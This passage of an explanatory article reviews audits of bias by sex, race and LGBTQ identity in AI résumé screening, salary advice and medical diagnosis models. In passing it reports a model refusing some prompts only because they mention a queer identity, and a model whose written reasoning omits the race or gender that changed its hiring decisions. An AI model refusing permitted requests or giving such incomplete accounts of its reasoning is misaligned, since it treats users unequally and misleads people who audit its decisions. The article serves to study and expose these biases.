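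Accounts conflict over how Amazon used the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had seen the recommendations. Dastin gives no figure for the size of the penalty, and nobody has shown that a particular woman lost a job because of it. The case is good evidence of what a model can learn from one employer's male-dominated files, but much weaker evidence about today's language models, which learn mostly from general text.

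### How a language model screens résumés

An employer can screen applicants with an LLM without training it on past hiring decisions. The employer's software sends the model an instruction, a job posting and a résumé, and asks for a score, a salary or a "yes" or "no". The model gives each possible next word a probability. If the software always takes the most likely word in a yes/no test, a candidate passes when "yes" has a probability above 50%. A name that lowers this probability by two points would therefore make a candidate at 51% fail but not change the result for one at 90%, so the test shows bias only among borderline applicants.

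Retrieval systems use an embedding model to turn the job description and every résumé into lists of numbers, then rank the résumés by how similar their numbers are to the job's. A recruiter might then read only the top 10%.

### An audit of 13 models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 13 models for gender bias on 6,006 real postings for entry-level American jobs. For each posting, they invented four sets of qualifications and work history. They gave each set to a man and a woman with distinctively Black names, and to a man and a woman with distinctively white names, which made 48,048 man-woman pairs per model. The models saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The table shows eight of the 13 models.

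| Model | Released | "Yes" answers | Only the man got a "yes" | Only the woman got a "yes" | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 1,750 | 827 | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1,137 | 3,926 | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 57% | 597 | 1,484 | 1.85 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 45% | 1,873 | 1,886 | None (0.03) |
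| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 46% | 1,991 | 3,008 | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 81% | 1,738 | 1,684 | None (0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | 499 | 586 | 0.18 for women |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1,208 | 1,531 | 0.67 for women |

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 95% of pairs. Those pairs add equally to the men's and women's success rates, so the gap comes entirely from the split decisions:

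(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 923 / 48,048 = 0.0192, or 1.92 percentage points

Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no significant gap. Gemma 4's 0.18-point gap could be due to chance, because it is not significant after a correction for the number of models tested. All four models released in 2026 had gaps below 0.7 points.

How much a gap matters depends on how many people the model accepts. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only a quarter of candidates, or about 22% of men and 28% of women. The men's rate was 79% of the women's, which just fails the "80% rule", an American rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's as a sign of disparate impact. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so the women's rate was 98% of the men's, but accepting so many would be little help to an employer with few places.

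A model can also treat men and women equally on average but still make arbitrary decisions about individuals. In nearly 8% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose only one of the two candidates for an interview. This happened more often than with GPT-3.5-turbo, but Gemini favoured men and women equally often. Some candidates therefore lost an interview because of their name, even though the model had no general preference for either gender.

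The audit has several limits. The candidates were fictitious, and the models received the employer, job title, location and date but no description of the work. The models gave one-word answers, which don't show how they would score or rank people. Gao and colleagues tested the models directly, but commercial hiring products may add their own instructions and filters. The claim that older models favoured men rests on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model tested that dates from 2023.

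Other audits support the finding that newer models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference in its own test on Japanese résumés. It also describes an audit by David Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. Smaller studies are less consistent. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o's scores were slightly higher for men's names in IT and almost equal in human resources. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that the effect of a gendered name varied with both the model and the résumé. One DeepSeek model, for example, raised its score for a human resources résumé only when the résumé had a woman's name.

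### Retrieval tests

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that the models they tested favoured men's names more often than women's. They added names to 554 real résumés and used three embedding models to match them to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each model and occupation, they tested whether men's and women's names were equally common among the top 10% of résumés. Men's names did significantly better in 14 of the 27 tests, women's names did significantly better in three, and the other ten showed no significant difference. The paper's abstract gives only the result for women's names, as 11.1% of cases, which can be misread as meaning that men's names did better in all the others.

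The overall result is also hard to reconcile with the comparisons within each race. Among white candidates, seven tests favoured women's names and five favoured men's. Among Black candidates, 18 favoured women's names and four favoured men's. Both sets of results can be true, because the pools of résumés differed, but the study is weak evidence that retrieval harms women in general. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and job title, more tests showed a gender gap, and the increase came entirely from tests that favoured women.

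*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieval models can react as strongly to changes unrelated to identity as to changes in race or gender. Some apparent gender bias in retrieval may therefore be a general sensitivity to changes in the input.

### Pay

The evidence of harm to women is more consistent for pay than for hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested whether seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, would hire a candidate and what they would pay. The models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and mostly rated women as better qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) found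 an average gap of about 1% between salary offers to men and women, much smaller than the real gap in American earnings.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions received average estimates 1% to 3% higher in all ten combinations of model and role. However, besides the different names, titles and pronouns, the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic".

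Keita and colleagues swapped the wording on 300 résumés and retested four of the models to separate the effect of wording from that of the applicant's stated gender. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four of the combinations, and accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in those four. A woman who describes herself in the same words as a man would therefore face a smaller gap than the overall one, and perhaps none with some models.

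Job seekers also ask chatbots for advice on negotiating salaries. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 requests for negotiation advice to four models, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended lower salary targets for women than for men. The average gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

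The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and share options and relocation help higher for men, although the requests did not mention family or preferences. Some women do prefer flexible hours to shares, but the models inferred this from a name. Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice. If they do, a woman could set a lower negotiating target before any employer has seen her application.

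### Matching people to stereotyped jobs

*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) tested six small open models on 332,044 real job ads from an Indian government portal. For each ad, the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time, Llama 3.1 41% and Gemma 2 87.3%.

A model that chooses women about half the time overall can still stereotype, for example by choosing women for every care job and men for every construction job. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi therefore adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose equal numbers of women and men. The models still chose them for different occupations, and most recommended women for lower-paid jobs. Among ads that stated a salary, the jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women paid about 9% less than those for which it chose men. For Ministral, the gap was about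 57%. Llama 3 instead chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more.

Forcing a model to choose between two people identified only by a title exposes its associations, but employers don't normally choose this way. An actual résumé would give the model much more information.

### Why the results conflict

Comparing the same model's results across studies is one way to find out whether the models or the tasks explain the conflict. The table also uses JobFair, a 2024 test on real résumés that Hoffstedde and colleagues summarise.

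| Model | Yes/no interview decision (Gao and colleagues) | Result on another task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Favoured men | Scored men's résumés lower (JobFair) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Favoured women | Estimated men's salaries $899 higher (Keita and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Favoured women | Chose the man for most job ads (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Favoured women | Advised women to ask for less (Born and colleagues) |
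| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No gap | Advised women to ask for less (Born and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No gap | Advised women to ask for less (Born and colleagues) |

The results clearly depend on the task, since every model in the table gave a different result when researchers changed the task. The studies also used different names, résumés and instructions, but Gerszberg's experiment kept those the same and still found that models preferred to hire women and to pay men more. A plausible explanation, which these studies did not test, is that the models have absorbed real pay gaps from their training text, while developers have worked harder on visible decisions such as whom to hire.

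Wording and context can change a result as much as the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they told models not to discriminate. When they added a description of the company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed the praise of diversity from Meta's company description, which they had suspected was the cause.

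Personality instructions had an even larger effect on Llama 3.1. It chose the woman for 11% of the ads when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told it to act like a disagreeable person, and for over 95% when they told it to be open to new experiences.

Seniority may explain part of the conflict between these findings. Gao's audit used only entry-level jobs, whereas most models in the Indian study favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Age could have a similar effect. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, ChatGPT scored older men's résumés highest but young women's above young men's. But the Japanese study found a preference for women as managers and doctors as well as secretaries and nurses. The imagined recruiter's seniority has no consistent effect either. In Keita's test, making the recruiter a senior expert widened the pay gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

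Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the reversal. In their account, early models copied the preference for men in their training text, developers then overcorrected, and later methods brought the models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this pattern: they favored men by 1.92 points in 2023 and women by 1.85 points in 2024, and showed almost no gap in 2026. The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested might also fit this explanation, because their developers tuned them for tasks such as matching documents rather than for giving answers that people approve of.

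The weak point in Gao and colleagues' explanation is its assumption that earlier models favored men. JobFair found that GPT-3.5 scored men lower, and most of the older models Gerszberg tested favored women in hiring, so models from 2023 did not generally favor men. The explanation remains a reasonable guess because Gao and colleagues did not test it directly by giving the same model the same résumés before and after post-training.

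### Race and gender together

Gao and colleagues pooled Black and white women when they calculated their gender gaps, so their figures can't show whether both groups had the same advantage over men. They found that models that favoured Black candidates also tended to favour women, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white candidates by 2.12 points and men by 1.92.

Other studies find that Black men do worst. In Wilson and Caliskan's retrieval tests, the models favoured white men's names over Black men's in all 27 comparisons. An and colleagues had language models score many randomised résumés and reported on VoxDev that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, white men always received the highest or second-highest salary offers.

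The racial results are as sensitive to method as those on gender. Wilson and Caliskan first used white names that were more common in web text than the Black names, to reflect the American population. When they used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 14 tests and white names in six. But real applicants' names are not equally common, so a model that penalises rare names will still put the people who have them at a disadvantage.

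The amount of discrimination found also depends on the threshold used to define it. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed one embedding model's rankings of white and Black men, looking at the top 50 candidates for each job. They found that 55% of the rankings were discriminatory under the 80% rule, but only 21% were under a 67% cut-off based on statistical significance. They also reviewed 28 sets of results from studies of fairness in hiring and found that 21 gave no measure of how much the results might vary.

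### Non-binary, transgender and gay applicants

Gerszberg and colleagues tested how language models treat non-binary applicants by adding "(they/them)" to gender-neutral names. The models generally rated these applicants as the best qualified, but did not consistently favor or disfavor them in hiring decisions. Mistral and the smallest Llama 2 model offered them lower salaries than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and another Llama 2 model offered them higher ones. The researchers note that the models may not have understood what "they/them" meant on a résumé. The models are also old, and newer ones handle such pronouns much better, at least in simple sentences.

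The larger audits can't show how a model treats openly gay or transgender applicants, because Keita and colleagues used only "she/her" and "he/him", and Gao and colleagues used only men's and women's names. Wilson and Caliskan report that experiments with human employers have found bias against queer applicants. Researchers could test models in the same way by adding a role in an LGBTQ student society to one of two identical résumés. Testing for bias against transgender applicants would also require cases in which a degree or reference carries a former name.

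### Does AI screening disadvantage women?

When recent language models decide whom to interview, they mostly treat women the same as otherwise identical men or slightly better, so current evidence does not support the general claim that AI screening discriminates against women. There is much stronger evidence that these models suggest lower pay for women, and some evidence that they steer women towards different and often worse-paid jobs. A preference for women is also discrimination, and an employer that used Claude 3 Haiku as Gao and colleagues did would have rejected men because of their names.

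These findings come from experiments, and real hiring could be more or less biased. Women's and men's actual résumés differ. Wilson and Caliskan cite research that found women more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men more often used "repaired" and "competed", and that these differences correlated with who got hired. A model that responds to such words could disadvantage women even if their names don't affect its output.

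There is less evidence about commercial systems. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite a study of Chinese job boards in which recommendation systems that used gender as an input produced systematic gaps between women and men. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan knew of no fully external audit of race or gender bias in AI résumé-screening tools. One audit done with a vendor's cooperation had found no adverse impact, but Wilson and Caliskan thought its assumptions made the result hard to generalise. An American court is still considering claims that the software company Workday's screening tools discriminated against women, among others.

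The effect on applicants also depends on what recruiters do with a tool's recommendations. If they interview only the people it approves, its bias goes uncorrected, but if they read every application, they may correct the bias or add their own. The audits by Gao and by Keita cover only the model's output, so they don't show which of these happens.

Asking a model to explain its decision may not help a recruiter notice bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

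## Misdiagnosis and unequal medical advice

Hospitals often learn later what was wrong with a patient, so researchers can estimate how often a medical model misses an illness in women and in men, which is rarely possible for hiring tools. But these estimates depend on medical records, and doctors have missed some illnesses more often in women.

Some medical models estimate the chance of a disease from a scan, a blood test or a patient's records. Language models can suggest diagnoses from a doctor's notes, summarise a file or answer a patient's question. Both kinds of model have done worse for women than for men in some tests, and equally well or better in others.

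### Blood tests and a single threshold

Doctors and models often make decisions by comparing a measurement with a threshold. A single threshold can work poorly for one sex when healthy women and men have different typical levels. In a hypothetical blood test, healthy men average 30 units and healthy women average 22. Liver disease raises the result by 20 units in both sexes, and individual results follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 10.

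| | Threshold | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 16% | 16% |
| Women, same threshold | 40 | 42% | 4% |
| Women, own threshold | 32 | 16% | 16% |

With a shared threshold of 40, a man is flagged when his result is 10 units above the healthy male average, but a woman is flagged only when hers is 18 units above the healthy female average. The test therefore misses far more ill women than ill men, even though it is equally informative for both sexes.

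Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, cite research showing that normal levels of several liver markers differ by sex. They rebuilt four kinds of model that earlier researchers had trained to predict liver disease, using a common dataset of 441 male and 142 female patients in India, and ran each one 100 times. In every model, the false negative rate was 2.6 to 24.1 percentage points higher for women, and the false positive rate was 7.4 to 18.2 points higher for men. Using the same threshold for both sexes would produce this pattern, although the study did not establish that as the cause.

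The problem did not show in overall accuracy. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model that earlier papers had rated among the best for this task, was right slightly more often for women than for men. But it also had the largest gap between women and men in missed illness, because it recognised healthy women well and ill women poorly.

Straw and Wu then added artificial records until the data contained 595 women and 595 men. The gap in missed illness shrank from 21.0 to 12.9 points in one model and reversed in another, but it barely changed in a third and grew from 24.1 to 29.2 points in logistic regression. One reason may be that they balanced the number of women and men but not the share who were ill. In the original records, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had liver disease. In the balanced data, 31% of the women and 54% of the men did, so a model could learn that women were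 much less likely to be ill.

Training data drawn mostly from men does more harm when the signs of a disease differ by sex. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023) trained models on the records of one sex and tested them on the other. It scored them by how often they gave a patient who developed liver cancer a higher risk than one who did not. A model trained on men scored 93% for men and 83% for women, while one trained on women scored 84% for women and 77% for men. A model trained on both sexes did better than either of these models.

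Separate models don't necessarily help women, though. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* (2026) found that training on each sex separately improved predictions of fatty liver disease for men, but predictions for women remained poor. The researchers point out that medical datasets have usually left out women's reproductive history and hormonal changes. Models trained on such data can't learn how these factors affect risk.

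Performance gaps do not always disadvantage women. A 2023 study is titled *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*.

### Chest X-rays

The best-known evidence of AI missing illness in women comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained models on three large American collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined. The combined set held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The models learned to predict which of a list of diseases an X-ray showed, or "no finding" if it showed none of them. The researchers counted an illness as missed when a model labelled an ill patient's X-ray "no finding".

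Models trained on two of the X-ray collections, and on the combined set, missed illness more often in women than in men. Models trained on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health missed it more often in men, but those X-rays may be less typical because the institutes' hospital admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying. In the collection with the fullest patient records, models missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

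A shortage of women is unlikely to be the main cause, because women made up 41% to 48% of each collection. Severe shortages can matter, as Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. Poor-quality data would tend to increase both missed illnesses and false alarms, but wherever women had the highest rate of missed illness, they also had the lowest rate of false alarms. These models erred towards classifying women as healthy, as the shared threshold does in the blood test example.

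The same models look fairer to women on another measure, the reliability of a "no finding" result. A woman with this result was generally less likely to be ill than a man with the same result, because a smaller share of the women were ill overall. A hospital that checked only this measure would see no problem for women, even if the model missed a larger share of ill women than of ill men.

The true gap could be wider than the measured one, because software extracted the study's labels from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist had missed a woman's illness, the study would have counted a model as correct for missing it too.

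Separate thresholds for women and men could equalise the rate of missed illness, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several difficulties. Sex is only one of the characteristics that matter, and covering every combination of sex, age, race and insurance category in their most detailed collection would require 180 thresholds, many of them based on very few patients. Equalising the rates of both missed illness and false alarms can also require deliberately making the model worse for one group, which is hard to justify in medicine.

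Newer imaging models still miss illness more often in some groups than in others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on both images and text, using one of the same X-ray collections. The rate of missed illness differed substantially within every category examined, including sex, age and race, and the gaps were wider between groups defined by a combination of these. The rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points, so an average for all women can hide large differences among them.

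### The same heart patient as a man and as a woman

Doctors sometimes mistake heart disease in women for anxiety, and a language model could learn to do the same from medical writing. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for this bias using notes on 50 real patients with heart or blood vessel disease from one American hospital database. They made a male and a female version of each note and asked the model 100 times per version to list the ten most likely diagnoses in order.

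The researchers then checked where the hospital's own diagnosis ranked in each list. It ranked significantly lower for women in eight of the 50 notes and for men in three, with no significant difference in the other 39. The table shows eight of the 11 affected notes, and a smaller number means a higher rank.

| Hospital's diagnosis | Average position for the man | Average position for the woman |
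|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) | 6.23 | 9.11 |
| Atrial flutter (a fast heart rhythm) | 8.88 | 10.61 |
| Carotid artery disease | 4.14 | 5.66 |
| Heart attack with a fully blocked artery | 2.02 | 2.75 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Coronary artery disease | 3.03 | 3.06 |
| Deep vein thrombosis (a clot, usually in the leg) | 1.43 | 1.02 |
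| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 1.98 | 1.42 |

Most of these differences are small. The aneurysm fell by almost three places, which could matter if a doctor orders tests only for the first few suggestions. Atrial fibrillation stayed at or near the top of the list for both sexes. Coronary artery disease, a key example in the paper's abstract, moved by only 0.03 places. An average rank above 10 means the diagnosis was usually missing from the list, as atrial flutter was for the woman.

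In four of the 11 affected notes, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman than for the man. The paper describes women as "misdiagnosed with anxiety instead of atrial fibrillation", but this overstates the result. In the atrial fibrillation note, anxiety ranked well below the correct diagnosis for both sexes, at an average position of 6.48 for the woman and 8.06 for the man. The atrial flutter note is more worrying because anxiety usually ranked above the correct diagnosis for both sexes, and by a wider margin for the woman.

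Every patient had heart or vascular disease, so the test could detect only missed diagnoses. If GPT-4o suspects heart disease too readily in men, that would appear as better accuracy for men. Running each version 100 times reduces the effect of chance differences between answers but doesn't rule out sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues found that rewording could change a medical model's answer about as often as a gender swap did. Krieger and colleagues call their results "hypothesis-generating" and note that an earlier evaluation of GPT-4, which used standard teaching cases, found no consistent gender difference in accuracy.

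The skew was larger when the researchers asked models to invent patients, as a teacher might for a medical course. GPT-4o made 93% of its heart attack patients men, compared with about 61% in American data. It overrepresented men in 11 of 15 conditions and women in the other four. Students who learned from such cases might be slower to suspect a heart attack in a woman, although the study did not test students.

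### Care notes, triage and eating disorders

A model can also disadvantage women by omitting details about their health. In the London study of 617 care records, Rickman found that Gemma's summaries used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. One summary said a man went into hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's version of the summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

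Rickman checked whether Gemma had instead invented illnesses for men. He found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks across the four models he tested, so omission explains the difference much better. Llama 3's summaries showed no such difference, so a council could have avoided the problem by testing both models on its own records.

Women fared slightly better than men in a test of seven language models on emergency triage, in which staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, used a set of 205 real emergency patients and made 12 versions of each usable case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. The models scored the cases from 1, the most urgent, to 5.

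| Model | Average score for men | Average score for women | Significant sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.95 | 2.68 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.59 | 2.44 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.76 | 2.65 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 3.06 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.86 | 2.87 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48 | 2.49 | No |
| o3-mini | 2.87 | 2.87 | No |

Asking the models to reason step by step removed the sex gap in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, but not in Claude 3 Haiku. In separate tests, step-by-step reasoning did little to improve triage accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that post-training may have caused the demographic preferences, as Gao and colleagues suggest for the preference for women in hiring. A more urgent score isn't always better, since it can take staff away from someone who needs them more. The bias test didn't check whether the man's or the woman's score was closer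 to the correct one.

Clinicians often picture a patient with anorexia as a thin, white, wealthy girl, and they can miss the illness in men. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 fictional cases and gave them to ten model versions from five developers. When the signs were clear, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whatever the patient's gender.

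In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed anorexia in 17.5% of women and 29.8% of men, and depression in 37.4% of women and 49.1% of men. About 45% of the answers for women were something else, such as another eating disorder, compared with 21% for men. The pattern varied by race and model. Latina women received an anorexia diagnosis in 13.8% of cases and Latino men in 1%, and the cheaper Llama and Mistral models diagnosed anorexia more often in women than in men.

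These cases had no single correct answer. One description said the patient denied being preoccupied with food and had no unusual concerns about body image, so a doctor could reasonably reject anorexia. The results show that gender changed the diagnosis, but they don't show which gender received the worse one. The researchers also allowed only one diagnosis per answer, which can turn a slight preference into a different result. Most of the models were already old when the study appeared.

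Critics have also faulted doctors' treatment of women's pain. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 test of three Chinese language models, Qwen's output suggested that women needed less pain medication. The biases varied by model and task.

### Advice for queer patients

In the most widely quoted finding about queer patients, language models recommended mental health assessments for some of them six to seven times as often as they should have. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the study in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases with different patient descriptions and collected 1.7 million recommendations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*.

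In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) describe the figure as six to seven times more than was clinically appropriate. This is a comparison with clinical need, not with other patients, for whom a model might also recommend too many assessments.

An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), supports this reading. It used 500 cases and compared each description of a patient's identity with the same case without one. GPT-4o's recommendations for mental health assessment rose by 40.6% when the patient was a transgender man, and Qwen-2-72B's rose by 36.4% when the patient was bisexual. These increases are large, but far below sixfold. Describing the patient as homeless raised GPT-4o's recommendations even more, by 73.3%.

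Both results could be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose doctors think that 10 of 100 patients need a mental health assessment. A model recommends one for 45 of them when the notes don't mention identity, and for 65 when the same notes identify the patients as transgender. Those 65 recommendations are 6.5 times the doctors' number but only 44% more than the model's own 45. Of the 55 unnecessary recommendations, the model would have made 35 without the transgender label.

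*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, also found a moderate effect. It collected 136,000 answers from ten models about 100 invented patients with digestive complaints. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman, and 1.44 times as high for a Black transgender man, as for a patient with no stated identity. If a model recommended an assessment for 20% of patients with no stated identity, odds 1.5 times as high would raise that to about 27%.

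The increase was significant only for some transgender identities, and it was about as large for patients described as unemployed or on a low income. Some of these patients may face more stress, and a doctor might reasonably ask about it. But an unneeded referral can delay the search for a physical cause, and it can lead a transgender patient to feel that the model is treating their identity as the problem. The researchers worded their questions in only one way and used cases written by one OpenAI model, so other wordings might give different results.

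Chang and colleagues examined the quality of the advice. With specialists in LGBTQ health, they wrote 38 questions and patient notes, 21 of which mentioned a queer identity, and gave them to four models from 2024. Depending on the model, medically trained reviewers found 43% to 62% of the answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned a queer identity and 47% to 65% when it didn't. The most common fault in both groups was inaccuracy. With so few prompts, one answer changes a model's score by about five percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

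The mistakes themselves differed. Gemini 1.5 Flash told a trans man that testosterone would suppress his sperm production and suggested freezing sperm, which he doesn't produce. When a man had a cough, Claude 3 Haiku cited his multiple male partners as a reason to consider Covid-19. It also refused to answer three of the 21 prompts that mentioned a queer identity and none of the other 17. Counting inappropriate answers gives equal weight to a mistake about screening intervals and one about a patient's anatomy, although the second could put someone off seeking care.

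### When sex or gender should change the answer

A paired test treats any change in the answer as a sign of bias, but in medicine some changes are correct. Lee and colleagues assumed that sex should not affect triage because the American scoring guidelines have no separate rules for women and men, though they acknowledge that sex can be medically relevant. Chang and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether a patient's identity should affect the answer, and their examples show how much this depends on the question.

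| Patient | Question | Should identity change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Lesbian woman | Does she need cervical screening? | No. The same guidelines apply as for other women |
| Gay man | What could cause two days of coughing and a runny nose? | No |
| Trans man | Is the standard estimate of kidney function accurate for him? | Possibly, if he takes testosterone, though the evidence is unclear |
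| Bisexual man | What should doctors offer after sex with a woman without a condom? | Yes. He may also have male partners, which can make preventive antibiotics appropriate |

None of the four models suggested the antibiotic doxycycline for the bisexual man. A model that gave the same advice regardless of a patient's orientation would pass a test for equal output but give him worse care.

The same symptoms can also point to different illnesses because some diseases are more common in one sex. Suppose a scan shows a certain shadow in 80% of people who have a disease and 10% of people who don't, and that 6% of the men and 2% of the women who have the scan are ill. The chance that a patient with the shadow is ill is then:

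Men: (0.06 × 0.8) / (0.06 × 0.8 + 0.94 × 0.1) = 34%

Women: (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 14%

A model that gave identical scans these two scores would be right if the 2% figure is accurate. But if that figure comes from records in which doctors missed half of the ill women, the true rate is 4%, and the same calculation gives a risk of 25%. A hospital that investigates every patient with a risk above 20% would then fail to investigate women who meet its threshold.

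Krieger's aneurysm result could have either explanation. This kind of aneurysm is much more common in men, so GPT-4o may have been right to consider one less likely in a woman with the same symptoms, even though it was wrong about this patient. Anxiety is harder to judge because doctors diagnose it more often in women, but some of those women had heart disease, so the higher recorded rate partly reflects the mistake that a model should avoid. To separate the two explanations, researchers need diagnoses that don't depend on a doctor's first impression, such as results from a definitive test given to every patient.

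Hormone treatment can change the levels that a blood test measures, so a model can't reliably choose a sex-specific threshold for a transgender patient from the M or F in their record. The model may need data on which organs the patient has and which hormones they take, and the patient may not want every department in a hospital to see that information.

### From test results to harm

None of these studies shows that a model's bias injured a patient. The researchers tested models on stored records or invented cases, and no doctor used the answers to treat anyone. Krieger and colleagues did not measure delays in diagnosis, and Lee and colleagues describe their work as an early, pre-clinical evaluation. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an article from Omar's institution, Mount Sinai, mentions tests in hospitals to measure real-world effects.

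McCalla and colleagues cite an analysis of reported incidents involving AI in health care, in which bias and discrimination were among the most frequent harms. Such reports suggest that the problem extends beyond experiments, but we can't tell from them how common it is, because many incidents go unreported and nobody counts the patients whom the same systems treated well.

Medical staff could correct a model's bias or add to it. A cardiologist who sees anxiety in sixth place on a model's list of possible diagnoses may ignore it. A tired junior doctor may trust the list too much (automation bias), especially if it confirms what the doctor already suspected about a woman with chest pain. Whether a biased model helps patients also depends on how well doctors diagnose without it. A model that misses 20% of heart attacks in women and 15% in men is biased, but it would help both groups if doctors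 working without it missed 30% in women and 20% in men.

A hospital could measure the effect directly by giving the model to only some of its emergency teams, chosen at random. It would then compare how long women and men with the same confirmed illness waited for the right diagnosis, with and without the model. To measure the effect on queer patients, it would also need data on sexual orientation and gender identity, which many hospitals don't record.

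## Risk scores for benefits, loans, sentencing and pregnancy

Job centres, benefit offices, lenders and courts score people much as hospitals do. They estimate the chance that someone will, for example, find work, cheat on benefits or commit another crime, and compare it with a cut-off. Some police forces also score the risk that a violent partner will attack again.

A common way to build such a score is logistic regression, which gives each feature a number of points, called a coefficient. The number is negative if people with the feature had the outcome less often than otherwise similar people. One person's points add up to a total, t, and a formula turns the total into a probability:

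probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

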